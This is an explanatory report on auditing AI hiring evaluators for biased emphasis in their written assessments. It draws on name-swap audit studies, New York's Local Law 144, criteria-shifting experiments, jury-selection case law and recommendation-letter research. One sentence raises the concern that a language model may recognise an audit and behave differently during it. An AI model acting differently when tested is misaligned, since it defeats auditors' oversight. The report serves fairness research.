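# Detecting bias in which evidence an AI evaluator mentions

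## How equal scores can hide unequal assessments

An AI evaluator is a system that reads material about a person and judges that person. It may rank a job applicant, comment on a student's essay or summarise someone's care notes. Giella (2026), in *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*, reports that this is already common in hiring, where employers' AI agents score and reject résumés before a person reads them. Many evaluators now run on large language models, programs trained on very large amounts of text, which can write about a candidate as well as score one. Checks for bias mostly look at the score, but the writing can also be biased.

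Suppose an employer runs a résumé through an AI evaluator twice, changing only the name from Emily Walsh to Lakisha Washington. The résumé lists six years in customer service, a promotion to team leader and an eleven-month gap between jobs. Both copies score 7 out of 10, but the written assessments describe Walsh as an experienced candidate who rose to team leader and Washington as an experienced candidate with an eleven-month gap in employment. Both descriptions are accurate, yet a manager who reads them will form different impressions of the same work history.

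The *record* is the material the evaluator gets about a person, here the résumé. The *write-up* is the text the evaluator produces. *Biased emphasis* is a difference in the write-up caused by the person's group rather than the record.

The Walsh and Washington write-ups differ in *evidence selection*, meaning which facts in the record each one mentions. If both had mentioned the gap, one as "a career break" and the other as "a period of unemployment", that would be *wording bias*, where the same fact is described differently depending on the person's group. If both had mentioned the promotion and the gap in identical words, but the promotion had decided one assessment and the gap the other, that would be *weighting bias*, where the same fact is decisive for one person and minor for another. Evidence selection is the easiest of these to measure, because whether a write-up mentions the promotion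 is a yes-or-no question. Weighting is probably the hardest, because it requires judging how much a fact contributes to the conclusion.

A single pair of write-ups is weak evidence of bias because language models usually choose their words with some randomness. Given the same résumé and the same name, a model can mention the promotion on one run and the gap on the next. This run-to-run variation is the *noise floor*, and a difference between two names suggests bias only if it is larger.

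### Treatment, impact and intent

American employment law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination that bear on the example, as National Law Review's *DOJ Reinterprets Title VII Disparate Impact* (2026) explains. *Disparate treatment* is treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and a legal claim requires proof of intent. *Disparate impact* arises when a practice that is neutral on its face has unequal effects. Parsons Behle & Latimer's *DOJ Issues Opinion Stating EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Are Unconstitutional* (2026) describes a rule that employees must be able to lift 100 pounds, which may shut out more women than men and is unlawful unless business necessity justifies it.

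Biased emphasis is a form of disparate treatment. If an evaluator stressed employment gaps in every write-up, and one group had more gaps than another, that consistent habit would have a disparate impact. But Walsh and Washington have identical records, so a consistent habit cannot explain why their write-ups differ.

An experiment that changes only the name can show quite conclusively that the name changed the output, but it cannot show why. A human recruiter who favours Walsh may dislike Black applicants, may believe that race predicts something about performance, or may not know that the name had any influence. With a language model, it is not even clear what intent would consist of. Such an experiment can therefore establish the causal part of a disparate-treatment claim, but establishing intent requires other evidence.

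In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion that the federal guidelines on disparate impact are unconstitutional. National Law Review describes the opinion as binding on all federal agencies, but Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* says it binds only the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which had asked for it. The opinion is not a court ruling, and private and state-law claims survive it, according to National Law Review's *DOJ Concludes EEOC Disparate-Impact Guidelines Violate the Constitution* (2026). Evidence that an evaluator treats identical records differently does not depend on how far the opinion reaches.

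### How an audit study works

The standard way to get such evidence is an *audit study*, an experiment in which researchers send out matched applications that differ only in a group cue and compare the responses. The names Walsh and Washington come from one of the best-known audit studies, *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), by the economists Bertrand and Mullainathan.

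They began with real résumés from two job-search websites, removed the names and contact details, and sorted them into higher- and lower-quality pools. They added features such as volunteer work, a certificate or a foreign language to the higher-quality résumés. They also moved résumés between cities. For example, they replaced the schools and employers on a Boston job seeker's résumé with Chicago ones and used the result as the template for a Chicago application.

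They took the first names most distinctive of White and of Black children from the birth certificates of babies born in Massachusetts between 1974 and 1979. They then asked people in public places in Chicago what race they would attribute to each name, with 30 respondents per name. Maurice and Jerome failed this check because many respondents did not hear them as Black names, although both are statistically distinctive.

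Between July 2001 and May 2002, the researchers answered more than 1,300 newspaper advertisements for sales, clerical, administrative and customer-service jobs in the two cities. They sent most employers four résumés, two from the better pool and two from the weaker one, and randomly assigned a Black-sounding name to one résumé in each pair. Each combination of race, sex, city and quality had its own voicemail number, so they could match every callback to a type of applicant.

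Employers called back 9.65% of the 2,435 résumés with White-sounding names and 6.45% of the 2,435 with Black-sounding names. At those rates, an applicant with a White-sounding name had to send about 10 résumés to get one callback, and an applicant with a Black-sounding name about 15. A White-sounding name was estimated to raise the callback rate as much as eight more years of experience would.

Before this experiment assigned names to résumés at random, researchers mostly compared Black and White workers who looked alike in survey data, but an employer always sees things that a survey leaves out. Others had sent pairs of actors to interviews, but no two actors are identical, and the actors knew what the study was for. When names are assigned at random, the same résumé goes out sometimes under one kind of name and sometimes under the other, and everything else about the applicants evens out.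 The two groups of résumés averaged 7.86 and 7.83 years of experience. A difference in callbacks that is too large to be luck must then come from the names.

The difference in callbacks must come from the names, which is a narrower claim than saying it came from race. Some employers may not have noticed the name, and a name can also suggest social class. Bertrand and Mullainathan examined social class using data on mothers' education, and found little relation between the social background of a first name and its callbacks. They left the employers' motive open and concluded that existing economic theories of discrimination explain their full results poorly.

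The bias was rarely visible in any single case, which also matters for write-ups. About 88% of employers treated the two groups equally, mostly by calling nobody, while 8.4% favoured the White-sounding applicants and 3.5% favoured the Black-sounding ones. Someone who looked at one employer, or even ten, could easily have concluded that there was no bias or that it favoured the Black-sounding applicants.

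Better résumés also raised callbacks more under White-sounding names, from 8.5% in the weaker pool to 10.8% in the better one, than under Black-sounding names, from 6.2% to 6.7%. This looks like a human parallel to weighting bias, with the same honours and certificates counting for more under one name than under the other. But the evidence is much weaker than for the main gap, because the two improvements differ by only about 1.8 percentage points, and the published counts imply a standard error (the typical size of a chance fluctuation) of about 1.6 points. A callback also doesn't show how the employer judged any particular line of the résumé.

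### Counting mentions

An AI evaluator's write-ups give some evidence of how it assessed each line of a record, or at least show which lines it mentioned. An AI evaluator also allows a more tightly controlled experiment, because a model that handles each request separately can read two copies of the same résumé under different names without seeing the other copy. An employer would notice the duplicate, which is why Bertrand and Mullainathan had to use different résumés and assign the names at random. Two copies of one record that differ only in a name, or in another sign of group membership, form a *name-swap pair*.

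With enough pairs and enough runs, the callback can give way to a new outcome: does the write-up mention a given fact? The *mention-rate gap* is the share of write-ups that mention the fact for one group, minus the share for the other group. For a fact *f* and groups A and B:

gap(*f*) = (A's write-ups that mention *f* ÷ all of A's write-ups) − (B's write-ups that mention *f* ÷ all of B's write-ups)

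Suppose the employer generates 200 write-ups under each name. The promotion appears in 124 of Walsh's (62%) and 94 of Washington's (47%), a difference of +15 percentage points. The employment gap appears in 36 of Walsh's (18%) and 70 of Washington's (35%), a difference of −17 points. The signs differ, but both results favour Walsh, because mentioning the promotion helps an applicant and mentioning the employment gap hurts. An auditor therefore has to decide beforehand which facts count as favourable.

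This is the same arithmetic as 9.65% minus 6.45%. It measures only evidence selection. If every write-up mentions the gap, its mention-rate gap is zero, even if the write-ups phrase or weigh it differently. Detecting those differences requires other measures, which come later along with the statistical tests.

### What a score audit leaves out

If every copy scores 7, an auditor who looks only at the scores in the same 400 outputs will correctly report no difference in scores. The assessments can still differ, because a score reduces a whole assessment to one number and many different assessments can produce a 7.

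Researchers have discarded this information even when they had it. In *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues took 801 real applications for teaching jobs in Texas and made eight versions of each, varying the applicant's apparent race and gender. They ran these through eight language models available in early 2024, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Sonnet. The main prompt asked for a prose summary of the candidate's qualifications as well as ratings from 1 to 5. The researchers requested the summaries to improve the ratings, and their main statistical analysis covered only the overall hiring rating. The design would also have been well suited to studying which evidence the models selected.

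The write-up can affect what happens to applicants even when their scores are equal, though it probably matters little if a score cut-off decides everything and nobody reads the text. A recruiter with five interview slots and twenty applicants who scored 7 needs another way to choose between them, and the write-ups are available. An interviewer who has read about a gap in a résumé is likely to ask about it. If another AI system takes the write-up as its input, it won't have any fact the first system left out unless it also receives the résumé.

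Regulation has so far focused on scores. New York City's Local Law 144, which the New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the first of its kind in the nation, forbids employers from using an automated hiring tool that hasn't had a bias audit in the past year. The New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) covers tools that issue "simplified output, including a score, classification, or recommendation". The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) specifies the calculations. The auditor computes each group's *selection rate* (the share of its members who move forward) if the tool selects people, or its *scoring rate* (the share of its members who score above the median of the whole sample) if the tool scores them. The auditor then divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate to get the *impact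 ratio*.

In the rule's example, 667 of 1,390 men (48%) and 555 of 1,181 women (47%) move forward, so the women's impact ratio is 0.979. In a second example, a tool scores applicants for "culture fit". 54.3% of men and 44.7% of women score above the median, so the ratio is 0.82. Walsh and Washington both scored 7, so they would fall on the same side of any median, and their write-ups would not be part of the calculation.

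Tags are an odd exception. The rule counts them as simplified output, including tags that assign a skill or trait to a candidate, and it treats receiving a classification as a kind of selection. A tool that tags applicants with "leadership experience" would therefore need a calculation of how often each group receives that tag, which is close to a mention rate. The required calculations don't cover the same remark if it appears in free text.

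Another weakness of impact ratios is that they normally come from historical data on real applicants, whose qualifications differ, so a low ratio may reflect the applicant pool as much as the tool. Gaebler and colleagues used name swaps for this reason. An auditor in New York may go further than the city's requirements, which are minimums. But the law does not require an employer to act on the results, as the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), although other anti-discrimination laws still apply. In December 2025, state auditors judged the city's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

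As of late 2026, Local Law 144 does not require anyone to examine the written rationales. In Illinois, amendments in force since January 2026 require notice about AI and prohibit its discriminatory use in employment decisions, as Cunningham and Witt (2026) summarise them. That ban is broad enough that it might well cover a slanted write-up that lost someone a job, but neither the ban nor the notice requirement obliges anyone to check the write-ups. California, the European Union and Britain have their own rules, which may differ on this point.

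Colorado's new law, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, comes closest to dealing with the reasons for a decision. It drops the earlier duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, as DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes. It instead emphasizes explanations after an adverse decision, correction of personal data and human review, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Colorado Rewrites Its Landmark AI Law* (2026). A rejected applicant in Washington's position could then learn that an employment gap counted against her, but she couldn't learn from that explanation whether the same gap would have come up under the name Walsh.

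## Stated reasons that shift with the person: hiring experiments and jury selection

An employer can reject one applicant for a real, job-related weakness that it would have overlooked in another. Psychologists have studied this in hiring. American courts have faced it since 1986 in jury selection, where judges have to decide whether a lawyer's stated reason for removing a juror is the real one.

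### Criteria that follow the preferred candidate

Weighting bias is easiest to hide when candidates have different strengths. If one applicant has more education and another has more experience, a fair-minded employer could prefer either. An employer who wants to hire a man can therefore say that the job calls for whichever he has more of.

Norton, Vandello and Darley (2004), in *Casuistry and Social Category Bias*, examined this behaviour in six studies of hiring and college admissions, covering gender and race. Participants inflated the value of their preferred candidate's qualifications relative to those of the competitors. They did this whether they favoured their own group or another, so hostility to outsiders can't be the whole explanation. Norton and colleagues call this *casuistry*, meaning the use of acceptable criteria to justify a choice that really rests on group membership.

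They also argue that casuistry makes people look unbiased to themselves as well as to others. If that is right, asking an evaluator for an honest explanation won't help much, because someone who has come to believe that a police chief needs a degree will say so sincerely. It is more useful to find out what that person would have said if the candidate had been strong in something else.

### Crossing gender with credentials

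Uhlmann and Cohen built an experiment around that question in *Constructed Criteria* (2005). They asked 73 students to assess a candidate for police chief. The candidate was either a man or a woman, and either streetwise (experienced in tough police work but with little formal education) or educated (well schooled but with less experience on the street). The students also rated how important various qualities were for the job. These were their average ratings for education:

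| Candidate | Candidate had the education | Candidate lacked it | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | 8.27 | 7.07 | +1.20 |
| Woman | 7.51 | 8.01 | −0.50 |

The average importance given to education rose by 1.20 points when the man had it and fell slightly, by 0.50 points, when the woman had it. The difference between the two shifts, 1.20 − (−0.50) = 1.70 points, measures the bias.

A plain name swap would probably have missed this. If an auditor had changed the gender on only the educated candidate's file, people would have rated the importance of education at 8.27 for the man and 7.51 for the woman, and the auditor might have concluded that people care more about education in men. The streetwise file would have given 7.07 and 8.01, which suggests the opposite. Averaging the two files would have given 7.67 for men and 7.76 for women, which is almost no difference. The auditor can see the bias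 only by keeping the files separate, because people rated education as more important when that helped the man or hurt the woman.

The same design would work for an AI evaluator, which may also reweigh facts in its explanations. An auditor could write one résumé with a promotion and an employment gap, and another with unbroken employment and no promotion, and run each under both names. If the evaluator treats the promotion as decisive for Walsh on one résumé and her unbroken employment as decisive on the other, but emphasizes whatever Washington lacks on each, then the importance it gives each fact depends on the name. An auditor who used only one of the résumés could mistake this for a fixed opinion about promotions.

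The students might instead have read the same file differently, and thought the educated man was better educated than the educated woman. To check this, Uhlmann and Cohen asked about the candidates' qualities as well as the job's requirements. The students disagreed about what the job required, but did not see the man and the woman as having different strengths and weaknesses.

For each participant, Uhlmann and Cohen also correlated how much of each quality the candidate had with how important the participant said that quality was. A correlation near +1 means that the participant most valued what the candidate had most of, and one near −1 means that the participant most valued what the candidate lacked. A high correlation for one participant proves little, since the candidate may suit the job. But the male and female candidates had the same files, so a higher average correlation for the men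 would indicate bias in their favour. This measure covers all the qualities at once, so the researcher doesn't have to guess which one people will use as the excuse.

### Committing to criteria in advance

The second experiment used a job stereotyped as female, a professorship in women's studies, and the criteria shifted in favour of women. In the third, the discrimination disappeared among participants who had to commit to hiring criteria before they learned the candidate's gender.

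This is some evidence that shifting the criteria helps to cause discrimination. If participants had already decided against a candidate and only needed an excuse, taking the excuse away might have changed their explanations but not their choices. The remedy is also easy to apply. An employer can write down how much education and experience should count before anyone opens an application, and can give an AI evaluator the same instructions. Fixed weights don't remove all discretion, though, because someone still has to judge whether eight years on patrol counts as "strong experience".

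The samples were small. The police-chief experiment split 73 students across four versions of the file, or about 18 per version. If we assume that individual ratings had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the 1.70-point estimate would have a standard error of about 0.7, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3 to 3.1 points. An experiment this small can suggest that an effect exists, but it can't estimate the size precisely, and its result could fairly easily be a fluke.

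### What the replication found

Tierney, Hardy and colleagues repeated the police-chief experiment with a much larger sample in *Creative destruction in science* (2020), combining it with materials from a follow-up that Uhlmann and Cohen published in 2007. They registered their analyses in advance, which prevents researchers from picking whichever test works. Uhlmann was on the team, so the replication was not fully independent, but this also makes it harder to dismiss the result as the work of hostile critics.

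The original effects did not replicate. Male evaluators slightly favoured the woman, by about 0.13 standard deviations, and female evaluators had almost no preference. The candidate's gender had no overall effect on the hiring criteria or how evaluators saw the candidate's qualities. In the original study, participants who shifted the criteria in favour of men considered themselves more objective. In the replication, participants who considered themselves highly objective tended to choose criteria that favoured women.

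Few experts expected this result. Tierney and colleagues asked 194 researchers to forecast the results, and 184 predicted that male evaluators would discriminate against the woman. The average forecast was a preference for the man of about 0.36 standard deviations.

The original finding may have been a false positive, or people may have changed, as more than 15 years had passed since the original experiments. Tierney and colleagues lean towards a third explanation, that participants now recognise this kind of study and overcorrect to avoid looking sexist. People who had taken part in similar studies favoured women more, but so did people who strongly rejected sexist beliefs, which could reflect either a sincere preference or a wish to look good. The explanations are hard to separate, but under any of them, the original result doesn't describe how people assess candidates today.

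The crossed design has held up better than the original finding. It can detect criteria that shift in favour of women as easily as criteria that shift in favour of men, and its results were informative when the expected bias did not appear. Participants in such experiments may guess the purpose, which is less of a concern in real hiring. Anyone who audits a language model faces the separate problem of whether the model can also recognise a test and behave differently because of it.

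The evidence for advance commitment is now mixed. The replication did not repeat the third experiment, and if there is no discrimination to begin with, commitment cannot reduce it. But Tierney and colleagues describe a large study by Ebersole (2019) that supports the general idea. In it, parents and prospective parents judged research comparing home care with day care. Some studies assigned children at random, and others statistically matched similar children. People who saw the results first tended to reject whichever method had contradicted their beliefs, but people who had to say beforehand which method was more valid did not. So in at least one setting, commitment can stop people from changing their standards to suit their beliefs, but the claim that it reduces discrimination in hiring still rests on a small experiment from 2005.

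### Reasons for removing jurors

The problem is harder in jury selection, because the decisions are real and nobody can repeat them. American trial lawyers may remove a limited number of prospective jurors by *peremptory strike*, traditionally without giving a reason. In *Batson v. Kentucky* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled that prosecutors may not use these strikes to discriminate by race. Once a defendant has presented initial evidence of discrimination, the prosecutor must give race-neutral reasons. The judge then decides whether those are the actual reasons or a pretext.

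*Race-Based Judgments, Race-Neutral Justifications* (Sommers and Norton, 2007) showed that plausible reasons are easy to find. In the experiment, college students, law students and practising attorneys acted as a prosecutor who had to remove one of two prospective jurors. One juror was familiar with police misconduct and the other was sceptical about statistics, and the experimenters varied which of them was Black. Race therefore varied independently of the jurors' drawbacks, much as gender varied independently of the candidates' strengths in the police-chief experiment.

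Participants were more likely to remove a juror who was Black, but they rarely mentioned race. According to the law review article *Negotiating Peremptory Challenges*, 96% gave either a juror's familiarity with police misconduct or a juror's scepticism about statistics as their most important reason. Both are sensible concerns for a prosecutor. A judge who heard only one of these explanations would have had no grounds to doubt it. The bias appeared only when the researchers compared the choices of many participants, some of whom had seen the jurors' races reversed.

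A trial judge has only one prosecutor and one panel of jurors, so the closest available substitute for an experiment is *comparative juror analysis*, which means checking whether the stated reason for striking a Black juror applied equally to white jurors whom the prosecutor accepted. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Miller-El v. Dretke* (2005), in which a Black man on death row in Texas won a new trial.

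According to Oxford University Press's edited version of the opinion, 20 of the 108 panel members were Black. Nine of them left for cause or by agreement. Prosecutors struck 10 of the 11 who remained eligible, or 91%, and one served. The Court thought chance was an unlikely explanation, but it found side-by-side comparisons more powerful than the statistics. If a prosecutor's stated reason for striking a Black panel member applies just as well to an "otherwise-similar nonblack" who serves on the jury, that is evidence of purposeful discrimination.

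The Court had evidence beyond the comparisons, including a jury-selection manual that emphasised race, a kind of evidence few cases have. The Death Penalty Information Center's *U.S. Supreme Court: Miller-El v. Dretke* also mentions unequal questioning and the shuffling of the jury panel.

### Unequal questions

In *Flowers v. Mississippi* (2019), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of Curtis Flowers, a Black man whom the same prosecutor tried six times for the murder of four people at a furniture store. Over the six trials, the prosecution struck 41 of the 42 Black prospective jurors it could have struck. At the sixth trial, it used six strikes, five of them on Black prospective jurors, and accepted one Black juror.

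If the prosecutor had chosen those six strikes at random from the 26 people presented for the jury, the chance of removing at least five of the six Black members would have been about 1 in 1,900. Luck is therefore a poor explanation, but that doesn't rule out a legitimate reason that happened to apply mostly to Black jurors. The murders took place in Winona, which has about 5,000 residents, and Black residents might have been more likely to know Flowers's family. A prosecutor could reasonably worry about a juror who did.

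The prosecution said it had struck Carolyn Wright, a Black prospective juror, partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the Wal-Mart where Flowers's father also worked. Three white panel members also knew many people in the case, but the prosecution never questioned them individually about ties to witnesses. It also did not follow up when white panel members turned out to have connections to Flowers's family.

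The prosecution asked the five Black jurors it struck 145 questions, an average of 29 each, and asked the eleven white jurors who served 12 questions, about one each. The prosecution said the jurors needed different questions because they had different characteristics, but the Court found that the trial record refuted this.

Unequal questioning is itself evidence of bias, and it also distorts comparisons between jurors. Someone who answers 29 questions will probably reveal something a prosecutor can object to, while someone who answers one probably won't, and will then look like a safer juror only because they were asked less. An AI evaluator that conducts interviews and chooses its own follow-up questions could create the same problem, but one that only reads résumés can't, because the record is complete before it starts.

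The prosecution also justified striking Wright by saying that she had worked with one of Flowers's sisters, which was incorrect. The Court treated a series of inaccurate explanations as a further clue to discriminatory intent, and identifying them required no comparison with a white juror. An auditor can likewise check each reason stated in an AI write-up against the record, although a false statement shows bias only if errors of that kind affect one group more than others.

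The Court relied on the strikes across all six trials, the strikes in the last trial, the unequal questions and the comparison with white jurors, taken together. It did not say that any one of these facts would have been enough. The prosecution's acceptance of one Black juror did not change the Court's mind. SCOTUSblog reports that Justice Kavanaugh, in the majority opinion, suggested the prosecutor might have accepted that juror as camouflage.

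### When nobody can rerun the decision

A true counterfactual for Carolyn Wright would be the same woman, with the same job, acquaintances and answers, but white. Comparative juror analysis instead compares real panel members, who always differ in more than race.

Comparing jurors can still refute a simple explanation. If knowing people involved in the case had been enough for a strike, the prosecution should also have struck the white jurors who knew them. Since it accepted them, that reason alone cannot account for the decision. The prosecution can reply that Wright's connections were closer, or that the combination of witnesses and workplace mattered. Some such replies are honest, but others are the kind of casuistry that Norton and colleagues described, in which the criterion grows more detailed until it fits only the juror the prosecutor wanted to remove.

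Courts therefore have to judge how similar the two jurors must be, since no defendant could succeed if the white juror had to be identical, and nearly every prosecutor would fail if any shared feature were enough. The five struck jurors and eleven seated white jurors in Flowers's last trial make 55 possible pairs. With several stated reasons for each strike, some overlap is likely even when the prosecutor is honest, which is a good reason to want other evidence as well.

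The justices split seven to two in *Flowers*. Justice Alito joined the majority but thought the case "likely one of a kind", according to The Federal Docket's *Flowers v. Mississippi (U.S. Supreme Court, June 2019)*. Justice Thomas, in dissent, saw no purposeful discrimination and argued that the Court had decided *Batson* wrongly.

Some stated reasons are hard to check because the record doesn't show whether other people had the same trait. The Equal Justice Initiative, a legal nonprofit, reviewed hundreds of court documents from Southern states and interviewed more than 100 Black people whom prosecutors had excluded from juries. NYU School of Law's *A Challenge to Peremptories* reports that prosecutors had justified strikes by citing "low intelligence", apparent arrogance or a way of walking. A transcript doesn't record how the white jurors walked, so failing to find a white juror with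 the same trait is weak evidence that a strike was fair, particularly when the reason is vague. The same applies when an AI write-up rejects someone for lacking "polish", because an auditor can't check a résumé for polish.

A more reliable method would take everyone to whom a stated reason applied and compare how often it was held against members of each group. One jury panel is usually too small for this, but an employer with thousands of stored write-ups would have enough data. An auditor could find every applicant with an employment gap of about a year and compare how often the write-ups held the gap against Black and white applicants. Those applicants would still differ in other ways, so the auditor would face the prosecutor's objection that the cases were not really alike. A name-swap pair avoids that objection because both copies contain the same gap and the same career.

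## Recommendation letters and performance reviews written by people

A professor who recommends a former student chooses which parts of several years' work to mention, much as an AI evaluator does with a résumé. Since at least 2003, researchers have searched such letters for biased emphasis, mostly by comparing letters about women with letters about men. But each letter describes a different person, unlike the two versions in a name-swap pair, so a difference in language may come from the candidates' gender or from their records.

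### Turning letters into data

Most of the studies sort words and phrases into categories and compare how often each category appears.

| Category | What it conveys | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic | Independence and taking charge | initiative, leadership, assertive |
| Communal | Warmth and concern for others | helpful, caring, nice |
| Standout | Exceptional quality | superb, outstanding, exceptional |
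| Ability | Talent | talented, creative, intellectual |
| Grindstone | Effort | hard-working, diligent, conscientious |
| Doubt raisers | Reservations about the candidate | "might make a good colleague" |

*Decoding the Reference Letter*, a training workshop on writing references in medicine, explains that agentic words match a stereotype of men and communal words match a stereotype of women. The term "grindstone", for words about hard work, comes from *Exploring the Color of Glass* (Trix and Psenka, 2003) and refers to the phrase about putting one's shoulder to the grindstone. Because nearly every letter is full of praise, a reader who sees effort praised and talent left out may conclude that the candidate has little talent.

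Trix and Psenka also described four kinds of doubt raiser. *Negativity* names a weakness, such as limited teaching experience. A *hedge* expresses uncertainty ("might not be the best"), and *faint praise* sets a low bar ("needs only minimum supervision"). An *irrelevancy* is a detail unrelated to the job, such as being active in church.

A computer can count words from a list in thousands of letters, but a simple count ignores how the writer used them. *Raising Doubt in Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and colleagues, 2018) quotes a letter that says "She is not the brightest, the most creative". A word count would probably record "brightest" and "creative" as praise for ability. Identifying phrases that raise doubt about a candidate therefore usually requires a human reader, which limits the size of the study.

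### From medical faculty to economists

Trix and Psenka read more than 300 recommendation letters for medical faculty at a large American medical school. *Gender and Racial Bias in Hiring* (Correll and Benard, 2006) reports that the letters for women were shorter, described less of their research, emphasised their teaching more and raised more doubts. But Trix and Psenka coded the letters themselves, knowing each candidate's gender and looking for gender differences, and they did not test whether the differences could be due to chance.

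*A Linguistic Comparison of Letters of Recommendation* (Schmader, Whitehead and Wysocki, 2007) examined letters for 277 people who had applied for chemistry and biochemistry jobs at a large American research university, and found more standout adjectives in the letters for men. *Gender and Letters of Recommendation for Academia* (Madera, Hebl and Martin, 2009) found that letters in psychology described women as more communal and less agentic than men, and that communal descriptions were associated with worse hiring judgments.

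Madera and colleagues later returned to the psychology letters to look for doubt raisers. The 624 letters were for 85 women and 89 men who had applied for eight assistant professorships in one department. They removed names and all signs of gender, then gave the letters to three coders who did not know the study's purpose. This fixed the most serious problem with Trix and Psenka's coding.

| Share of letters with | Women | Men |
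|---|---|---|
| At least one doubt raiser | 54% | 51% |
| Two or more | 13% | 7% |
| Negativity | 14% | 10% |
| Hedging | 20% | 15% |
| Faint praise | 30% | 24% |
| Irrelevant information | 12% | 16% |

Letters about women averaged 0.69 doubt raisers, compared with 0.55 for letters about men. The overall gap was narrowly statistically significant (t = 2.24, where about 2 is the usual threshold) after adjusting for letter length and for publications, teaching and other details of the candidate's career. Male and female writers showed the same pattern. Irrelevant remarks were an exception, appearing in more of the letters about men.

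Eberhardt, Facchini and Rueda (2023), in *Gender Differences in Reference Letters*, had far more data. Their 11,846 letters came from 5,655 writers and supported 3,721 economists, 29% of them women, who applied to one British department between 2017 and 2021. They concentrated on the last 200 words of each letter, where the writer normally sums up the candidate, and gave rare words more weight than common ones:

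weight of a word in a letter = (times it appears in the letter) × log[(1 + number of letters) ÷ (1 + number of letters containing the word)]

In this collection, a word that occurs in 500 letters gets more than four times the weight of one that occurs in 6,000. A letter's grindstone score is the sum of its grindstone words' weights, adjusted for length. To check the categories, the researchers asked academic economists to sort the words themselves, and 195 did so, with broad agreement.

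Letters for women scored 0.05 to 0.06 standard deviations higher than letters for men on grindstone words and lower by about the same amount on research words. Ability, standout and teaching words showed no significant gap. If the scores followed a bell curve, a gap of 0.05 standard deviations would mean that a randomly chosen letter for a woman had a higher grindstone score than one for a man only about 51% of the time. Nobody could notice that by reading letters one at a time, and detecting it takes thousands of letters.

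Explicit recommendations differed more. About 24% of the letters contained a strong positive signal about where the candidate should get a job, such as calling them a great hire. Letters for women were 3 percentage points less likely to contain one. This is probably the more important result for a department that skims the last paragraph for such a signal.

*Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students* (Hirtle and Kovner, 2024, revised 2025), a second large study of economists, also covers race. It examines 6,400 letters for more than 2,200 graduates from 2018 to 2021. Letters for women and for Black or Hispanic candidates were weaker in some respects, and letters for Asian candidates were notably less positive overall. Women and Asian candidates were also less likely to be recommended to a top department.

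### Results that disagree

The gender gap in standout words found among chemists did not reappear among economists, despite the much larger sample. The psychologists' letters contained more doubts about women than about men, but the economists' letters contained about as many negative signals for each gender. Women got shorter letters than men in Trix and Psenka's sample, but letters of about the same length in Madera and colleagues' sample (an average of 706 words for women and 691 for men).

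Some studies find almost no bias. *Linguistic Analysis of Racial and Gender Biases in Letters of Recommendation* covers 431 letters for applicants to a neurology residency, the hospital training that follows medical school. It reports no significant gender differences overall. Full professors did use more gendered language about men, but the study split its letters by the writer's gender and rank, and with so many comparisons this difference could have appeared by chance.

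*Gender-based differences in letters of recommendation written for ophthalmology residency applicants* reports differences in four measures from LIWC2015, a standard text-analysis program that produces about 90. The four are "authentic", "leisure", "feel" and "biological processes". If the researchers tested most of the measures at the usual 5% level, about four would differ by chance. It is also hard to think of a theory of gender bias that would have predicted these four.

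The grindstone gap has better support. It appeared in both the medical letters and the economists' letters. Eberhardt and colleagues also found it without a preset list of words, using the LASSO, an algorithm that picks out the words that best predict the candidate's gender. It associated "determined" and "hardworking" with women and "creative" and "thinker" with men.

### Do doubt raisers change readers' judgments?

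Madera and colleagues tested whether doubt raisers, which are more common in women's letters, affect readers. They asked 305 professors to read a one-page letter for a junior research post and rate the candidate from 1 to 7. The letters differed only in the candidate's gender and in one sentence. In the control version, the writer expected the candidate to be a "solid independent researcher".

Readers gave the control letter an average rating of 3.78 for research. When the letter said the candidate lacked the skills to be the best researcher the reader had ever seen, the average was 2.89, about 0.7 standard deviations lower. It was 3.52 with faint praise ("better than average"), which was not significantly different from the control, and 3.96 with a remark about skiing and photography. None of these sentences significantly changed the ratings for teaching, so readers seem to have applied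 the doubt about research only to research.

Letters with hedging received an average rating of 3.43, 0.35 points below the control. Madera and colleagues report this as a significant drop, but their published averages support it only weakly, because the difference has a standard error of about 0.22. The control sentence was also fairly lukewarm, so all the doubt raisers might have looked worse compared with a letter that called the candidate outstanding.

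Readers penalised men and women about equally for the same remark. The disadvantage to women would therefore come from writers making such remarks about them more often, and a hiring committee that treated every letter fairly would still pass that disadvantage on. A manager who read AI write-ups fairly could do the same.

Combining the two halves of the study gives a rough estimate of the harm. The share of letters containing negativity was 4 percentage points higher for women, and negativity lowered ratings by 0.89 points. For hedging, the figures were 5 percentage points and 0.35 points. Together, these differences would lower women's ratings by an average of about 0.05 points on the seven-point scale, if remarks in real letters do as much damage as those in the experiment. This average would come from large losses for a few women and none for most.

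### When the same behaviour earns a different rating

A word count also misses weighting bias. *Inside the Black Box of Organizational Life* (Correll, Weisshaar and colleagues, 2020) looked for this in written performance reviews at a large technology company. It distinguished *viewing*, how managers describe an employee's behaviour, from *valuing*, how much that behaviour counts towards the employee's rating, and found gender differences in both. For example, descriptions of taking charge were associated with the highest ratings for men but not for women.

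Viewing covers which evidence a reviewer selects and how they word it, and a difference in valuing is weighting bias. Suppose 30% of men's reviews and 30% of women's reviews mention taking charge, so the mention-rate gap is zero. If men whose reviews mention it score 0.4 points higher than other men, but the same gap among women is only 0.1 points, subtracting gives a 0.3-point difference in valuing. The police-chief experiment used the same kind of subtraction, but the researchers had written the candidates' files.

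In real reviews, the same phrase can refer to different achievements. A man who "took charge" may have run a larger project than a woman described the same way. A manager may also choose the rating first and then look for words to justify it.

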